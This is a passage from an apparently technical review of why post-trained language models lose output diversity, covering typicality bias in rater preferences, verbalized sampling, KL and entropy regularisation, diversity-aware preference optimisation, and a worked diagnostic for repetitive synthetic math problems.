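Their case for the method begins with the people who supply preference data. If raters like familiar text, they will tend to prefer the more familiar of two equally good answers. Zhang and colleagues write the learned reward as

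r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y) + ε,

where r_true is how useful the answer really is, π_ref(y) is the base model's probability for it (a stand-in for familiarity), α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt. Putting this reward into the KL-regularised optimum gives

G(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β).

Among equally useful answers, only the first factor varies. If the two correct answers have reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their odds stay at 9 to 1 for every β without the bias. With the bias, if α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the odds become 81 to 1.

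To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings, the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17–19 percentage points when it went from one standard deviation less probable than the other answer to one standard deviation more probable.

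Zhang and colleagues measured α using the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, the total is 200 times the average, so the formula's α should be about 0.57/200, or 0.003. At β = 0.1, the exponent is then 1.03, which is almost no sharpening, whereas the unadjusted α would give 6.7. At β = 0.001, the adjusted α gives 3.9. By this calculation, typicality bias matters a lot when the KL penalty is very weak and not much when it's strong.

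Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. Clear writing is often more predictable than muddled writing, so part of α may reflect raters' good judgement. And the bias can't explain variety lost before any preference training, such as the 62% that Olmo 3's Think line lost during SFT. Typicality bias is probably real, but the evidence that it is a central cause of the narrowing is weak.

### What verbalized sampling achieved

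A remedy can work even if the theory behind it is incomplete. The table gives averages from *Verbalized Sampling* across the language models tested. Semantic diversity is a percentage based on embeddings. For one model per task, people rated the diversity of pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored quality.

| Task and measure | One answer per request | Plain list of five | Five answers with probabilities |
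|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, semantic diversity | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, semantic diversity | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, semantic diversity | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Poems, quality | 61.9 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
| Stories, quality | 59.3 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| Jokes, quality | 84.0 | 82.8 | 82.8 |

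A plain list achieves 59–89% of the gain on the embedding measure. In the human ratings, the probabilities account for more of the gain for poems and stories, but each rating averages only about 30 pairs of texts. Quality fell by one to three points on average, with large differences between models. The score for GPT-4.1's poems fell from 68.6 to 63.7, while the score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's poems, which that model graded itself, rose from 60.6 to 69.7.

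*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) independently tested verbalized sampling by asking models for every valid answer to simple questions. With the paper's own list prompt, GPT-4o covered 93% of the valid answers within 100 attempts, compared with 78% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. An 8-billion-parameter Llama covered 92% and 89%, respectively. The paper concludes that verbalized sampling does about as well as a plain list, or worse. The test doesn't cover creative writing, and it doesn't challenge the finding that lists beat single requests.

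A model can also repeat the same list across requests. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name a US state 100 times, it said California 95 times and named only one other state. With verbalized sampling, it named 20 states, and California came up five times. But those 100 answers came from five requests for 20 answers each, so if no list repeated a state, all five lists contained the same 20 states.

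Average similarity between pairs is a poor way to detect this. If six requests for five jokes all return the same five jokes, 83% of the pairs still consist of two different jokes.

### Whether prompting can undo the loss

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from the Olmo 3 checkpoints that diversity loss "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". This only appears to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who measured what a model can produce when people ask for something other than one answer. The main inference-time change that Karouzos and colleagues tested was stopping the Think models from writing out their reasoning, which leaves the request unchanged. A model that strongly favours one joke when asked for one can still produce others when the request changes.

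The conclusion is worded too broadly. Zhang and colleagues also tested the 70-billion-parameter Tulu models at each stage of post-training. With ordinary prompts, semantic diversity fell from 22.5% in the base model to 5.3% after DPO. Verbalized sampling raised it to about 15%, two-thirds of the base model's level. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that having a model think in different languages makes its answers more varied.

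That two-thirds may be an overestimate, because some of the variety within a list comes from the model avoiding repetition. Prompts of this kind also can't reverse some losses. After enough one-sided training, Dierking and colleagues' models often failed to give the other side's answer even when asked for it directly.

Running verbalized sampling on the Olmo 3 checkpoints would be a fairer comparison. Researchers could make 16 separate requests, draw one answer from the list each request returns, and score the 16 answers with the measures Karouzos and colleagues used. Identical lists would lower the score.

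### KL penalties and entropy bonuses

A KL penalty limits drift from the reference model, so it can preserve variety only if that model's outputs are varied. But in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, a stronger penalty reduced variety.

Karouzos and colleagues suggest the opposite remedy, reinforcement learning with no KL penalty, because the Think line regained a little variety at that stage. But the Instruct line lost variety at the same stage, also without a penalty. On GSM8K, the stage removed 37% of the base model's diversity. So dropping the penalty can't be enough by itself.

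Entropy bonuses are there to keep a model exploring during reinforcement learning. In Sinha and colleagues' grid world, a bonus didn't stop the model from abandoning one of two equally good destinations. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, apply entropy to whole answers and give it its own weight, η. Their objective is

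expected reward + η H(π) − β H(π, π_ref),

where H(π) is the entropy of the model's answers and H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives answers that the reference model finds unlikely. If η equals β, this is the ordinary KL penalty. Solving it in the same way as before gives

G(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/η) · exp(r(y)/η).

Suppose 60% of raters prefer poem A to poem B, and the reference model is equally likely to write either. A standard reward model would score A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. With the ordinary penalty at β = 0.1, the trained model writes A 98% of the time. With η = 1, it writes A 60% of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer it.

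Matching the proportions of people's preferences is a good target when people differ in taste, but a bad one when some of them have made mistakes. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset. They got the best results from settings between the two extremes.

Raising η can lower the quality of answers to a factual question. Suppose the reference model gives equal probability to one right answer, with a reward of 1, and ten wrong answers, each with a reward of 0. The optimal policy gives the right answer more than 99.9% of the time at η = 0.1, but only 21% of the time at η = 1.

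### Rewarding unusual answers

*Diverse Preference Optimization*, by Lanchantin and colleagues, keeps the DPO objective and changes which pairs of answers the model learns from:

1. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. The best answers form one pool and the worst form another.
3. The most unusual answer in the good pool becomes the preferred one.
4. The most ordinary answer in the bad pool becomes the rejected one.

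The size of the pools limits how much quality the method can lose. With 16 stories and pools of four, the preferred story ranks fourth at worst. If the top four score 9.0, 8.9, 8.8 and 8.7, the method gives up at most 0.3 points per pair, but if they score 9, 7, 6 and 5, it could give up four. Lanchantin and colleagues measured how unusual a story was by the model's own log-probabilities, which can reward odd wording as well as new ideas. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) re-implemented the method with entropy instead, so results from one version may not carry over to the other.

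MARA also rewards rare answers more, but it didn't restore Qwen3-1.7B's semantic diversity to its starting level. Rewards that depend on a whole set of samples have done better where distinct outputs are easy to count. Examples are packing in GANs and Sinha and colleagues' rescaled rewards for language models on puzzles with many valid solutions.

### Changing the data

Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who care about variety to take SFT examples from more than two models. They didn't test this directly, and their results are mixed. The Instruct line's broader data raised variety at SFT, but the line still finished slightly less varied than the Think line. They acknowledge that broader data may slow the loss of variety without raising the final level. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces* is more encouraging, because its gain in problems solved lasted through reinforcement learning.

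Fine-tuning data also affect loops, as they did in Llama 2, but the property that helps against loops is a lack of repetition within each text. A dataset of 10,000 near-identical answers, none of which contains repetition, might prevent loops and still produce a monotonous chatbot.

Keeping real data in the training set is a remedy for the collapse caused by recursive training. In Le's trigram lines, adding even a little new human text at each generation saved many rare words. Keeping real data doesn't help a GAN that drops modes, because the GAN already trains on real data. A chatbot can likewise lose variety in post-training even if its developer keeps every human-written page for pretraining.

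Filtering can make the losses worse, as Le's filter for likely text did. Labels on AI-generated text affect a model only if a developer uses them to decide what to train on. Le always knew which text was human, so the results with new human text indicate how well perfect labels might work. Results would presumably be worse if some labels were missing or false.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

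The table summarises the evidence. Entries in italics are expectations based on how the failure works, not experimental results.

| Remedy | Missing modes or many-to-one collapse in a GAN | Diversity loss after post-training | Repetition loop | Recursive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Doesn't apply | Small gains, then gibberish | Stops many loops | *Adds errors along with rare content* |
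| Nucleus or min-p sampling | Doesn't apply | No clear advantage over plain sampling | Nucleus sampling stops most loops, as plain sampling does | *Removes rare content* |
| Repetition penalty | Doesn't apply | *No effect on separate answers* | Works best as part of training | Made models worse |
| Asking for a list | Doesn't apply | Large gains, but lists can repeat | *No effect* | *Helps if the lists vary* |
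| KL penalty | Doesn't apply | Mixed results | *No effect* | Doesn't apply |
| Entropy bonus | *Helps if it covers whole images* | Failed in a grid world; a moderate bonus on whole answers did better | *Little effect* | Doesn't apply |
| Rewards for sets of samples | Packing worked well | Works where a program can count distinct answers | *No effect* | *Helps only if it guides the choice of data* |
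| Broader fine-tuning data | *No effect* | Helps at SFT, but may not last | Helps if the data are less repetitive | Four source models did slightly better than one |
| Keeping real data | No effect | *No effect unless post-training uses them* | *Little effect* | Slows or stops the losses |
| Filtering generated data | Doesn't apply | A filter for correctness reduced variety | *Helps if it removes loops* | Depends on what the filter selects |

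A team needs more than one measurement to find out which column applies. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends tracking entropy, the share of distinct n-grams and the spread of rewards during training, and diagnosing collapse if all three fall together. That rule could miss a serious loss of diversity like the one in the Think line, whose stories became far more alike in meaning while their wording became more varied.

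Suppose a team uses its aligned model to write mathematics problems for training a smaller model, and notices that nearly all the latest ones are about shopping. It could proceed like this:

1. **Read some of the problems.** If single problems repeat the same sentences, the team has loops and should look at the decoding rule first. Here, each problem reads well.
2. **Rerun the previous setup.** The team tries the old model version with the current prompt and sampling settings. If the old version also writes about shopping, the prompt or the settings are probably to blame, and changing them back is the cheapest fix. Here, the old version still writes varied problems, so the model itself has changed.
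3. **Compare the stages of training.** The team samples 16 problems per prompt from the base model and from each later checkpoint, discards the unsolvable ones, and counts the different situations. Say the averages are nine for the base model, eight after SFT and three after DPO. Most of the loss then occurred during DPO.
4. **Check where the training data came from.** If the new model had trained on problems from the old one, the team would need to train a copy without them to see whether recursion played a part. Here, people wrote all the examples and preferred answers, which makes recursive training an unlikely cause.
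5. **Try a quick remedy.** The team asks for lists of five problems and checks that separate lists differ. It also has the base model write some problems and checks the answers separately.
6. **Test the result on the smaller model.** The team trains one copy on each set, with the same number of problems, and keeps the set that gives the best scores on new problems.

Some evidence supports the remedies in step 5. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 competition problems in different ways and fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on each set. The model solved 40.7% of test problems before this training. It solved 34.5% after training on problems written one at a time, 42.1% with plain lists, and 45.5% with verbalized sampling. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the problems, plain lists and verbalized sampling did about equally well, at 42.5% and 42.8%. In *BARE*, a small Llama also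 learned more from problems written by a base model than from problems written by the instruction-tuned version.

To make the aligned model's output more varied, the team will have to change the DPO stage, for instance by choosing preference pairs as Lanchantin and colleagues do. Adding old human-written problems to the smaller model's training data would fill some of the gaps in that data, but the aligned model would keep writing about shopping.
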